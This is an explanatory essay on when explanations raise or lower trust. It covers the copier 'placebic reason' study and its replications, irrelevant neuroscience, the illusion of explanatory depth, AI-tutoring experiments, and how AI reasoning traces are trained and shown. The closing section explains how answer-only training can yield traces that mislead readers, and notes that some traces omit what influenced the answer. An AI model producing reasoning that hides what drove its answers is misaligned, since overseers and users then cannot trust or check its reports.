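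The effect of an explanation seems to depend a good deal on what the reader is doing when it arrives. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, many people learned the answer to the Linda puzzle from one short argument. They had already committed to a different answer, so they could test the argument against it. A pupil reading a textbook usually has no rival answer and little reason to doubt the author.

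A learner may also overestimate her progress. Gerjets and colleagues varied how much explanation accompanied worked examples in probability. Longer explanations took more time to study and did not improve test scores, but Lee and Anderson report that students who received them felt they had learned more successfully.

### Whom children believe

Young children can check very little of what adults tell them, so what they learn depends heavily on which adults they believe. They can decide this partly by judging the reasons adults give. For example, "It rains because water falls from the sky" is circular, since it only restates that it rains, while "It rains because the drops in the clouds grow too heavy to stay up" gives a cause.

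In *"Why Does Rain Fall?"*, Corriveau and Kurkul (2014) had three- and five-year-olds listen to one person who gave circular explanations and another who gave non-circular ones. The five-year-olds preferred the non-circular explanations. The three-year-olds did so only when the explanations were short, possibly because they lost track of the longer ones. Children of both ages then preferred to get explanations of new things from the person who had given the non-circular ones.

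The researchers also asked whose names for unfamiliar objects the children would accept, and only the five-year-olds favoured the better explainer. Someone who can explain why it rains may not know what a strange tool is called, so the five-year-olds were generalising further than the three-year-olds from the same evidence. A good explainer may well know other things, but O'Neill's question about the fishmonger, "To do what?", applies here too. The three-year-olds' narrower trust may have been better calibrated, although they may simply not have connected explaining well with knowing names.

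Mercier, Bernard and Clément (2014), in *Early Sensitivity to Arguments*, asked three-, four- and five-year-olds to choose between two speakers who disagreed. Children of every age tended to side with a speaker who gave a good argument over one who gave a circular argument. When one speaker gave a circular argument and the other gave none, the four- and five-year-olds favoured the circular argument, but the three-year-olds and a comparison group of adults did not.

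A circular argument is a placebic explanation, yet the older children gave it some weight. Mercier and his co-authors suggest that the children took it as a sign that the speaker was dominant. Perhaps the children had also learned that people who seem to be giving a reason usually have one, and applied that rule to a case where it fails. Either way, an empty reason may persuade some children when they hear no better one.

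### Learning from a language model's explanations

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation for a particular learner and answer her questions about it. This removes one weakness of textbooks, which give every reader the same explanation. But it does not make the learner less passive, and she can now ask for the answer as easily as for the explanation.

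Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave 1,200 people math practice problems in an experiment first circulated in 2023 as *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Some people saw only the correct answers, and others also saw explanations written by a language model. Everyone then took a test on new problems without help. Those who had read the explanations did better, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried each problem before seeing the explanation. This fits the older finding that explanations help most when readers have already done some thinking themselves. People who read the explanations also felt that they had learned more, and in this case they were right.

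That comparison was with bare answers, but a student without a chatbot may have to work the problem out. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot users with students who had no AI. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with their usual notes and books, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. They then sat an exam without any of these aids.

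During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI.

Many students had used the plain chatbot to get answers. It also made many mistakes in mathematics, and learning from its wrong solutions may have lowered some students' marks. Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes, so they might do less harm, but a student who copies a correct answer still gets no practice at finding it.

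Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. Within the assisted group, developers who left the coding to the assistant tended to score worst. Those who asked it to explain the code, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored much better. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

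## When does an explanation raise trust it has not earned?

Some of the students who read longer explanations of probability felt they had learned more when they had not. An explanation can also make a reader surer of an answer without giving any useful information about whether the answer is right. To study this, psychologists keep a feature of good explanations, such as the word "because" or a mention of the brain, and take out the information. If people respond better with the feature than without it, the feature must be persuading them. Some of these effects have held up well when other researchers repeated the experiments, but the evidence for the most famous one, from an experiment at a copying machine, is weaker than most retellings suggest.

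### "Because I have to make copies"

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) suspected that people often respond to the form of a request without attending to its content. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a "placebic" (empty) one, "because I have to make copies". People seldom want a copier for anything else, so the placebic reason added no information, and anyone attending to the content should have treated it like the bare request.

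The experimenter also mentioned having either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Placebic reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

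The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and her co-authors concluded that people grant small favours out of habit when they hear something in the form of a reason, and start to think when the favour takes more effort. They also allowed that people might have been thinking all along, but not about the reason.

In another of their experiments, they sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the 10 secretaries who received it as an unsigned request, the most common form of memo at their workplace, returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in less common forms. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will return it more often.

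The copier result also depends on very few people. Fourteen of 15 agreed to a small favour when given a placebic reason, and 9 of 15 agreed without one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14. Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error, and this one is just above that threshold. The placebic reason also raised agreement by 33 points more for small favours than for large ones, but that difference has a standard error of 19, so it falls below the threshold.

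Popular retellings tend to leave out the large favours. Gelman criticises a business book by Jonah Berger, a marketing professor, for crediting the persuasion to the word "because". Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the placebic one and 62.5% when given the real one, so the content of the reason may well have mattered. Answering a critic in 1985, Langer and her colleagues made the more modest claim that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not."

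Valerie Folkes, who criticized Langer's work, ran four studies of her own. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, she reported that people at copying machines agreed to a request less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies did not reproduce Langer's result, although Folkes had not copied the original conditions exactly.

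*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) identifies one direct replication, which succeeded. Placebic reasons raised compliance there by 0.67 standard deviations and real ones by 0.69, but the analysis left out 34 of the 163 participants. Two looser replications found smaller effects, between 0.15 and 0.43.

Heino and his colleagues found no effect in their own trial. They sent 280 Finnish vocational students daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor, and began half of the messages with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Over the week, the typical student wore the monitor for 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without. However, these students had already agreed to wear the monitors, and some may not have read the messages.

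A placebic reason, one that adds no information, may make people somewhat readier to grant a trivial favour. It is much less clear that such a reason makes a claim more believable, because someone can let a stranger go first without accepting any claim. When Mercier, Bernard and Clément tested belief more directly, adults did not prefer a speaker who gave a circular argument to one who gave none.

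### Irrelevant brain science

The evidence is better for irrelevant scientific detail. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues reported what they called the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe the original experiments and repeat them with some changes in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*.

Weisberg's participants read about findings in psychology and rated an explanation of each from −3 to +3. One finding, the "curse of knowledge," is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, merely restated the finding. Some participants read a version that also mentioned brain scans linking the curse to frontal-lobe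 circuits involved in self-knowledge. That link doesn't help explain the mistake, since any mistake in thinking involves some part of the brain.

Among 81 people without training in neuroscience, adding irrelevant remarks about neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. The average rating of good explanations hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.90. The remarks also made bad explanations more satisfying to 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the remarks were added.

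Väth and colleagues asked 430 people online to rate explanations of 18 findings, collecting 1,624 ratings. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings from less expert people, but there was no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. If it helps both equally, it works like the merely persuasive explanations in the earlier chatbot example. An explanation's quality made surprisingly little difference. Good explanations averaged 0.89, and bad ones, which explained nothing, averaged 0.20.

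Julia Fischer, one of the researchers, had also used the curse of knowledge as an example in her lectures in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version of the explanation from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, the brain remark lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely affected the bad one. Results varied widely from year to year, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students. This is only weak evidence against the effect because results from a single example can easily be misleading. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

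In the broadest study of the question, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but reliable effect on laypeople's judgments. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they judged how convincing it was or gave a jury verdict. Irrelevant neuroscience may therefore increase readers' enjoyment of an explanation more than their willingness to act on it.

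People might prefer explanations with irrelevant neuroscience because the addition makes them longer. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found among 322 participants that people do prefer longer explanations, but according to Väth and colleagues, several experiments have shown that length alone does not account for the effect. Brain images don't seem to account for it either. The 2015 paper describes an experiment in which adding one to irrelevant neuroscience text made no further difference.

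Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) added irrelevant detail from a more basic science to explanations in several fields, such as chemistry to an explanation in biology. People preferred these explanations too, so the effect is not limited to neuroscience. They seem to like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. This preference is often sensible, because many good scientific explanations do refer to them, but it misleads people when those parts or processes are irrelevant to the question.

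According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also favour explanations with more causes, and explanations that name the phenomenon without giving a cause. For example, a man who cannot sleep may feel that he has learned something when his doctor tells him he has insomnia.

### Feeling that one understands

Readers may also accept a poor explanation because they think they understand it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people believe they know how everyday things work in much more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

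1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (a vague idea of how something works) to 7 (a thorough knowledge of its parts and how they interact). They then rated their understanding of 48 items, most of them devices.
2. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how a few of the items worked, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and rated their understanding of each again.
3. They answered a question that required the same knowledge, such as how to pick a lock, and gave another rating.
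4. They read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had really known before reading it.
5. They rated how well they understood the item now.

The ratings fell once people had tried to explain the items, and rose at the last step. The rise suggests that the task had not simply made people less confident about everything. In further experiments, Rozenblit and Keil found a smaller drop for facts, such as national capitals, and little or none for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People can easily tell whether they remember a capital city, but they may mistake seeing a zip work, or knowing the names of its parts, for knowing how it works. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues later found a similar drop when they asked people to explain how political policies would work.

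These experiments bear on trust only indirectly, because they measured how much people thought they knew, not how much they trusted someone else's explanation. But someone who thinks she understands a mechanism has little reason to look for missing steps in another person's account of it. The patient with high blood pressure may nod at her doctor's explanation about kidneys, then find that she can't explain to a friend how extra salt and water raise blood pressure.

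An explanation that is easy to take in can add to people's feeling that they know something. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Shana Carpenter and her colleagues tested its effect in 2013 with two videos of the same short talk about why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the speaker stood upright, looked at the camera and talked smoothly. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Viewers of the smooth talk expected to remember more of it, but on a later test they remembered about as much as viewers of the halting one.

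The same seems to apply to print. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often. Few of them are likely to have known where Osorno is, and fluency probably matters less when people have better evidence.

People who know a subject well usually explain it more smoothly than people who are guessing, so a listener who can't check the content may reasonably treat fluency as some evidence of knowledge. Fluency becomes misleading when the speaker has rehearsed the words without knowing the subject, or has had help writing them.

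### Empty explanations of a computer's advice

Machine learning researcher Adrian Weller has worried that a company might give users an empty explanation of its software just to soothe them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether this would work in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They mocked up a nutrition app and asked 30 people to use it to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

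Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten saw placebic explanations, such as a request for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations, for example that the app would use her details to calculate how many calories she needed. These explanations also said how certain the system was of each recommendation.

Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, the median was the same for placebic and real explanations. People who had seen placebic explanations also tended to agree that the app had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked.

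The explanations may also have affected what people did. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose the salad, whereas four of the ten in each of the other groups did. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because their groups were so small. All of their participants had a background in computing.

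A bigger problem is the wording of the placebic explanation, which told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the sentence also claims that the salad would give the best result. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the claim about the salad without being impressed by the reason. If so, the experiment tested an unsupported assertion as much as an empty explanation.

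*My, my, how can I resist you?*, a later study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found the opposite effect. Participants judged whether a song had been a winner or a loser at the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also saw a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. Participants mostly preferred their own intuitive choices, and an explanation may have given them something to disagree with.

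An app with a few fixed sentences also differs greatly from a chatbot that writes a new explanation for every question. Researchers have since tested chatbots whose "thinking" text was independent of the advice, and deceptive explanations written by AI. Both are closer to what people now read.

### When readers are harder to persuade

Langer's results suggest that people pay more attention to a reason when agreeing would inconvenience them. Even the large favour at the copier meant only a few minutes' wait, so it is hard to say whether people would do the same when their health or savings were at stake. Irrelevant explanations can still influence important decisions. Väth and colleagues describe experiments by Silas and others in which scientifically irrelevant neuroscience affected people's intentions to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Someone who badly wants to make the right decision may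 read an explanation carefully and still not know enough to see which parts are irrelevant.

Motivation changes what people respond to. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read a message containing either two or six arguments, from a speaker who seemed either likable or unlikable. Some of them expected to discuss the topic at a later session, and so had a reason to read carefully. They changed their opinions more when there were six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability and not to the number of arguments. But a reader can count arguments without evaluating them, so Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on the final exam is better evidence that motivated readers attend to the quality of arguments.

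Expertise protects people against irrelevant detail more reliably than against empty explanations. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. But the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations was not clearly wider than other people's, and some experts gave restatements a 2 or a 3. In a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts did distinguish the two, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The two studies may have defined expertise differently. Väth and colleagues ranked people by their qualifications, and only 84 of their participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Experts can also overestimate how well they understand their own subject, which may make them less careful with explanations that sound familiar.

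Readers need less expertise to spot an obvious fault in an explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people the decisions of an image classification system, along with explanations that varied in how much sense they made to a human. Those who saw the weaker explanations underestimated how often the system was right, even though they had seen its decisions. They noticed that the explanations were poor, but gave this too much weight as evidence against the system.

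## When does an explanation lower trust?

Nourani's participants trusted an image classifier too little because its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation can also lower trust if it gives more detail than the listener can use, shows that the speaker was weighing his own interests, or reveals values the listener rejects. Lower trust is sometimes the right response. In the earlier chatbot example, informative explanations led the reader to reject more wrong answers.

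### Weak reasons

A poor argument can put off people whom the issue affects, because they pay attention to the quality of the arguments, as the students facing a final exam did. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that when an issue did not affect people personally, the expertise of the source mattered most. Inattentive readers may even be impressed by the number of arguments. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which inattentive readers agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

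These experiments show less than they seem to about why weak arguments fail. Petty and Cacioppo defined a weak argument as one that produces mostly unfavourable thoughts when people are told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) repeats Daniel O'Keefe's objection that this makes the theory hard to disprove, because if careful readers responded equally well to strong and weak arguments, the researchers could conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments. An experiment reported in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggests that "quality" in this research mixes how well an argument supports its conclusion with whether it mentions something people like. For example, an argument that a new exam would frighten students into working harder might be sound and still put them off.

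Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, even when people agree that the evidence supports it. Brown University (2011), where they worked, describes one of their questions. Participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and estimated the chance that such cars would make up at least a fifth of the American fleet by 2025. Those who also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who did not. Other people, who saw the sentence about the credit on its own, rated it as evidence in favour, according to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online summary of the research.

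The researchers called this the weak evidence effect and found it in five experiments. In one, described by Scharfenberg (2011) in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, they recruited 98 people about a month before the 2010 American mid-term elections. Some read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race, which made them less willing to bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives. Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. A reader thinking about a $250 credit, for example, may overlook petrol prices and better batteries.

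If that is the reason, the lower estimates are a mistake. But a listener can have good reason to trust a claim less after hearing a weak argument for it. Suppose half the flats on an estate agent's list are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones are near a bus stop. A buyer who spots the bus stop herself should raise her estimate that a flat is good slightly, from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that 80% of the good flats and 30% of the bad ones also have a better selling point, such as new wiring, whether or not they are near a bus stop. The agent always mentions the better point if there is one. In a list of 1,000 flats, the bus stop would be the best selling point for 90 good flats and 280 bad ones. If the agent mentions only the bus stop, the buyer should therefore lower her estimate to 90 in 370, or 24%.

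Ulrike Hahn used similar reasoning to explain why people can be "damned by faint praise". If a referee writes only that James is punctual and polite, the reader assumes there was nothing better to say. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) apply the idea to persuasion in general in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. They predict that weak evidence will backfire only when listeners think the speaker is trying to persuade them and would have led with his best evidence. They found this pattern in a game in which contestants showed a judge some sticks from a hidden set to convince him that the set was long or short.

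Fernbach and his colleagues had considered this explanation and reported an experiment that they thought ruled it out. Both explanations may be right in different cases. The inference is reasonable when the speaker knows the subject, wants to persuade and has had the chance to give his best reason, but not when a friend mentions the bus stop while talking about something else.

### More detail than people want

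Online courses with thousands of students often have them grade one another's work. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested how much to tell these students about their grades. An algorithm adjusted the marks from each student's peers to account for biased or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only the resulting grade, and others also saw an explanation of how and why the algorithm adjusted marks. A third group saw the explanation and the original marks.

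Students who got the grade they expected, or a better one, trusted the system about equally whatever information they saw. Among those who got a lower grade than expected, trust fell if they saw only the grade but not if they also saw the explanation. Showing them the original marks as well removed the explanation's benefit. Kizilcec concluded that designers should give people neither too little information nor too much. He suggested that students looked closely at the explanation only when their grade disappointed them, much as readers in the persuasion experiments paid attention to arguments when the issue affected them.

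This was an early result from a small sample, 103 students according to the marketing research company WARC. If Kizilcec divided them evenly, only about 34 saw each version, and only some of those were disappointed. He also could not assign disappointment at random, so the disappointed students may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having overestimated their work.

The amount of detail may not have caused the drop in trust. Only the third group saw the marks their peers had given them. A student who finds that one classmate gave her 9 and another gave her 4 has good reason to trust the final grade less. But if the marks confused her, or she resented losing a point to the adjustment, the drop would have had little to do with the system's accuracy. The experiment measured students' trust but not whether the grades were right, so it cannot show which of these happened.

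Later tests have not shown that there is a best amount of detail. In an online experiment on an algorithm for university admissions, 199 participants used explanations that showed different amounts of the algorithm's workings. Some explanations clearly improved understanding, but none changed how much people trusted the decisions. But the participants were not applying to the university, so they resembled Kizilcec's satisfied students more than his disappointed ones.

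### Helping without counting the cost

Suppose a doctor tells his patient, "I checked whether referring you would put us over budget, and it won't, so I've referred you." She gets the referral, but she also learns that he might refuse one next time because of the budget. She might have trusted him more if he had referred her without explaining why.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this reaction with a model called the envelope game. Two people, Anna and Ben, play repeated rounds.

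1. Anna receives a sealed envelope stating what she would gain by letting Ben down. The gain is usually small but occasionally large.
2. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or let Ben down.
3. Ben sees both decisions and chooses whether to carry on. If he does, there may be another round.

Suppose Anna and Ben each get 1 point in every round in which Anna cooperates. If she lets him down, she gains 2 points in four-fifths of rounds and 10 points in the rest, and he loses 5 either way. As long as Ben carries on, there is an 80% chance of another round, so a lasting relationship averages five rounds and is worth 5 points to Anna.

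If Anna opens the envelopes and Ben stays as long as she cooperates, she will cooperate when she finds 2 points but let him down when she finds 10, because 10 is more than the relationship is worth to her. Ben then averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points per round, so he would do better to leave.

Suppose instead that Ben leaves as soon as she opens an envelope. By opening it, she can get at most what it contains, which averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. That is less than the 5 points she gets by leaving it sealed and cooperating, so she does best not to look, and Ben can safely stay.

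In general, let *a* be Anna's gain from a round of cooperation, *w* the chance of another round, *p* the chance of a small temptation, and *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ the small and large temptations. Cooperating without looking is stable if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p c*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

whereas cooperating after looking is stable only if *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ. People who look have to resist the largest temptation, but people who don't look only have to resist the average one.

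This is why a good outcome earns less trust when it follows calculation. In a round with a small temptation, Anna would cooperate whether she was committed to Ben or merely calculating, so Ben learns little from her cooperation about what she would do if the temptation were large. He learns more from seeing her open the envelope. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a coworker who is asked to proofread a paper and wants to know how many pages it has.

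Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. They measured calculation by whether people checked the cost of helping or how long they spent considering it. People calculated less when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating won more trust and proved more trustworthy.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. FORRT's database of replications records one failure in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The failure comes from *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments and confirmed 14. They tested only one result from each paper, so the failure does not count against everything Jordan and colleagues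 reported.

Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran larger experiments in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, each with 1,306 pairs of people in Britain. One member of each pair saw that somebody had cheated a stranger, and could pay to help the victim. She knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and could check the exact price before deciding. Her partner then chose how much of a separate 10p to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that amount, and she decided what share to return.

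When their partners could see whether they checked the price, 69% of people checked it, compared with 78% when their partners couldn't. Other versions of the experiment let people punish the cheat instead, or check how much their action would affect the other person. The table gives the average shares for people who helped or punished.

| What people could check | Entrusted to those who didn't check | Entrusted to those who checked | Returned by those who didn't check | Returned by those who checked |
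|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost of helping | 63% | 61% | 49% | 44% |
| Benefit to the person helped | 63% | 62% | 48% | 45% |
| Own cost of punishing | 49% | 51% | 46% | 44% |
| Harm to the person punished | 46% | 48% | 38% | 40% |

The only statistically significant difference in the table was that helpers who didn't check their own cost returned more than those who did. Observers who understood the game best did trust helpers who hadn't checked more, entrusting them with 68%, compared with 63% for those who had. Distrusting people who count the cost of helping therefore seems justified, but the amounts the two groups of helpers returned differed by only about 5 percentage points, so checking is a weak guide to how any one person will behave. The results don't give good grounds for distrusting people who think before they punish, since those people may be worried about doing harm.

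People also judge character by the speed of a decision. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked participants about men who had found wallets full of cash. Participants gave a man more credit for returning the wallet, and more blame for keeping it, if he decided quickly than if he took a long time. They took speed as a sign that the man had no doubts.

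The speed of a decision is weaker evidence of character when the decision is difficult for reasons that don't cast doubt on the person's motives. A doctor may hesitate to refer a patient for a scan because of his budget, or because the scan is risky for her. If he explains that he was worried about the risk, she has no reason to doubt his motives, and she may think him more competent for having considered it.

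### Reasons that reveal unwelcome values

Listeners may also trust a speaker less because his reasons show that he would do things they think are wrong. In a well-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, may say that he should be pushed because five lives outweigh one. Others refuse to push him because they think killing him is wrong, whatever the result.

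Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments*, found across five studies that people preferred those who refused to sacrifice one person for several, rating them as more moral and trustworthy and trusting them more in games played for money. One reason, suggested by the envelope game, may be that someone who will harm a person whenever the total benefit is large enough might one day harm his own partner, whereas someone who rules out such harm doesn't stop to work out the benefit.

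A much larger study, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people object to the harm and not to consequentialism as a whole. It tested 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who endorsed sacrificing some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who endorsed another consequentialist position, helping everyone equally instead of putting their own citizens first.

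Listeners may reasonably refuse to give power to a leader whose values they reject, but it is less clear that they should expect him to cheat them. Capraro and colleagues (2018) compared expectations with behaviour, using a trolley dilemma in which opening a trapdoor would drop someone into the trolley's path. Participants expected people who refused to open it to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers than people who would open it. But when both groups played games for money, they behaved about equally well.

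A speaker's values also don't show whether his factual claims are correct. A health minister might defend closing a small hospital by saying that a few patients will die on the longer journey but many more will survive because the larger hospital has better surgeons. A voter who finds this reasoning callous may vote against him, but she would need the hospitals' survival rates to judge whether he is right about the surgeons.

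## What reasoning do AI systems show, and why do developers show, shorten or hide it?

A doctor decides for himself whether to tell a patient that he checked his budget before referring her, but when she asks an AI system for advice, the system's developer usually decides how much of its reasoning she can see. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models, have both changed what they show since 2024. How useful the displayed text is to a reader depends partly on how models come to produce it.

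### How models came to write out their steps

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own output. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may fail at a hard problem if it has to answer straight away. If it generates intermediate results first, it can use them in later steps.

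Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the displayed reasoning, Claude divides 1071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, and then divides 462 by that remainder, which leaves 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the answer is 21.

At first, people had to ask for such steps. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison traces the trick of telling a model to "think step by step" to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Researchers also put worked examples into their questions for the model to imitate.

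Developers then trained models to write out steps without being asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that learned in this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems out of 15, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

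### Text that serves the answer

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that some developers, including DeepSeek, have used training methods that reward only the final answer. A trace that reaches the right answer through abbreviations and false starts receives the same reward as one that gets there in clear steps. A trace that explains the problem clearly but ends in a wrong answer receives nothing. This training makes traces better at producing right answers, but it does not reward making them clear to a reader.

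Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds. Between losses, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down the results she needed later, but not all the mental arithmetic behind them, and she might use private abbreviations. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

In their notation, *S*₀ is the user's question, *M* is the model, and each step adds one token to the end of the text:

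*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

The model receives only *S*ₖ at each step, so the text has to contain every earlier result that the next step needs, but it does not have to show how the model obtained those results.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. A program that calculates them might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It gets the last number from (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1), but someone who sees only the list can't tell that. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Its answer would be just as accurate, because it would subtract 10 before reporting it, but a reader would misunderstand every entry in the list.

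These examples show that a trace could help a model while misleading a reader, but they don't show how often that happens. In experiments described in a later section, some real traces left out things that influenced the answer. Still, many traces are readable because models first learn language from human writing, and a reader can check a readable step whatever its role in producing the answer. For example, a reader can confirm that 462 is 3 × 147 + 21 even if Claude found the answer some other way.

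### What users see

AI systems display several kinds of text about their reasoning, and they produce most of it for the user's benefit.

| What the user sees | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model generates it before answering | Reaching the answer |
| Reasoning summary | A model rewrites the trace | Giving readers the main ideas |
| Post-hoc explanation | The model generates it after answering | Justifying the answer |
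| Progress note | The model generates it between steps of a task | Telling the user what is happening |

Full traces are easiest to find with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ronacher (2026) notes in *What Is Reasoning* that these traces can be long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to separate them from what users normally see. OpenAI hides the traces of the models it hosts, but it lets developers see them in its open-weight gpt-oss models, as its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

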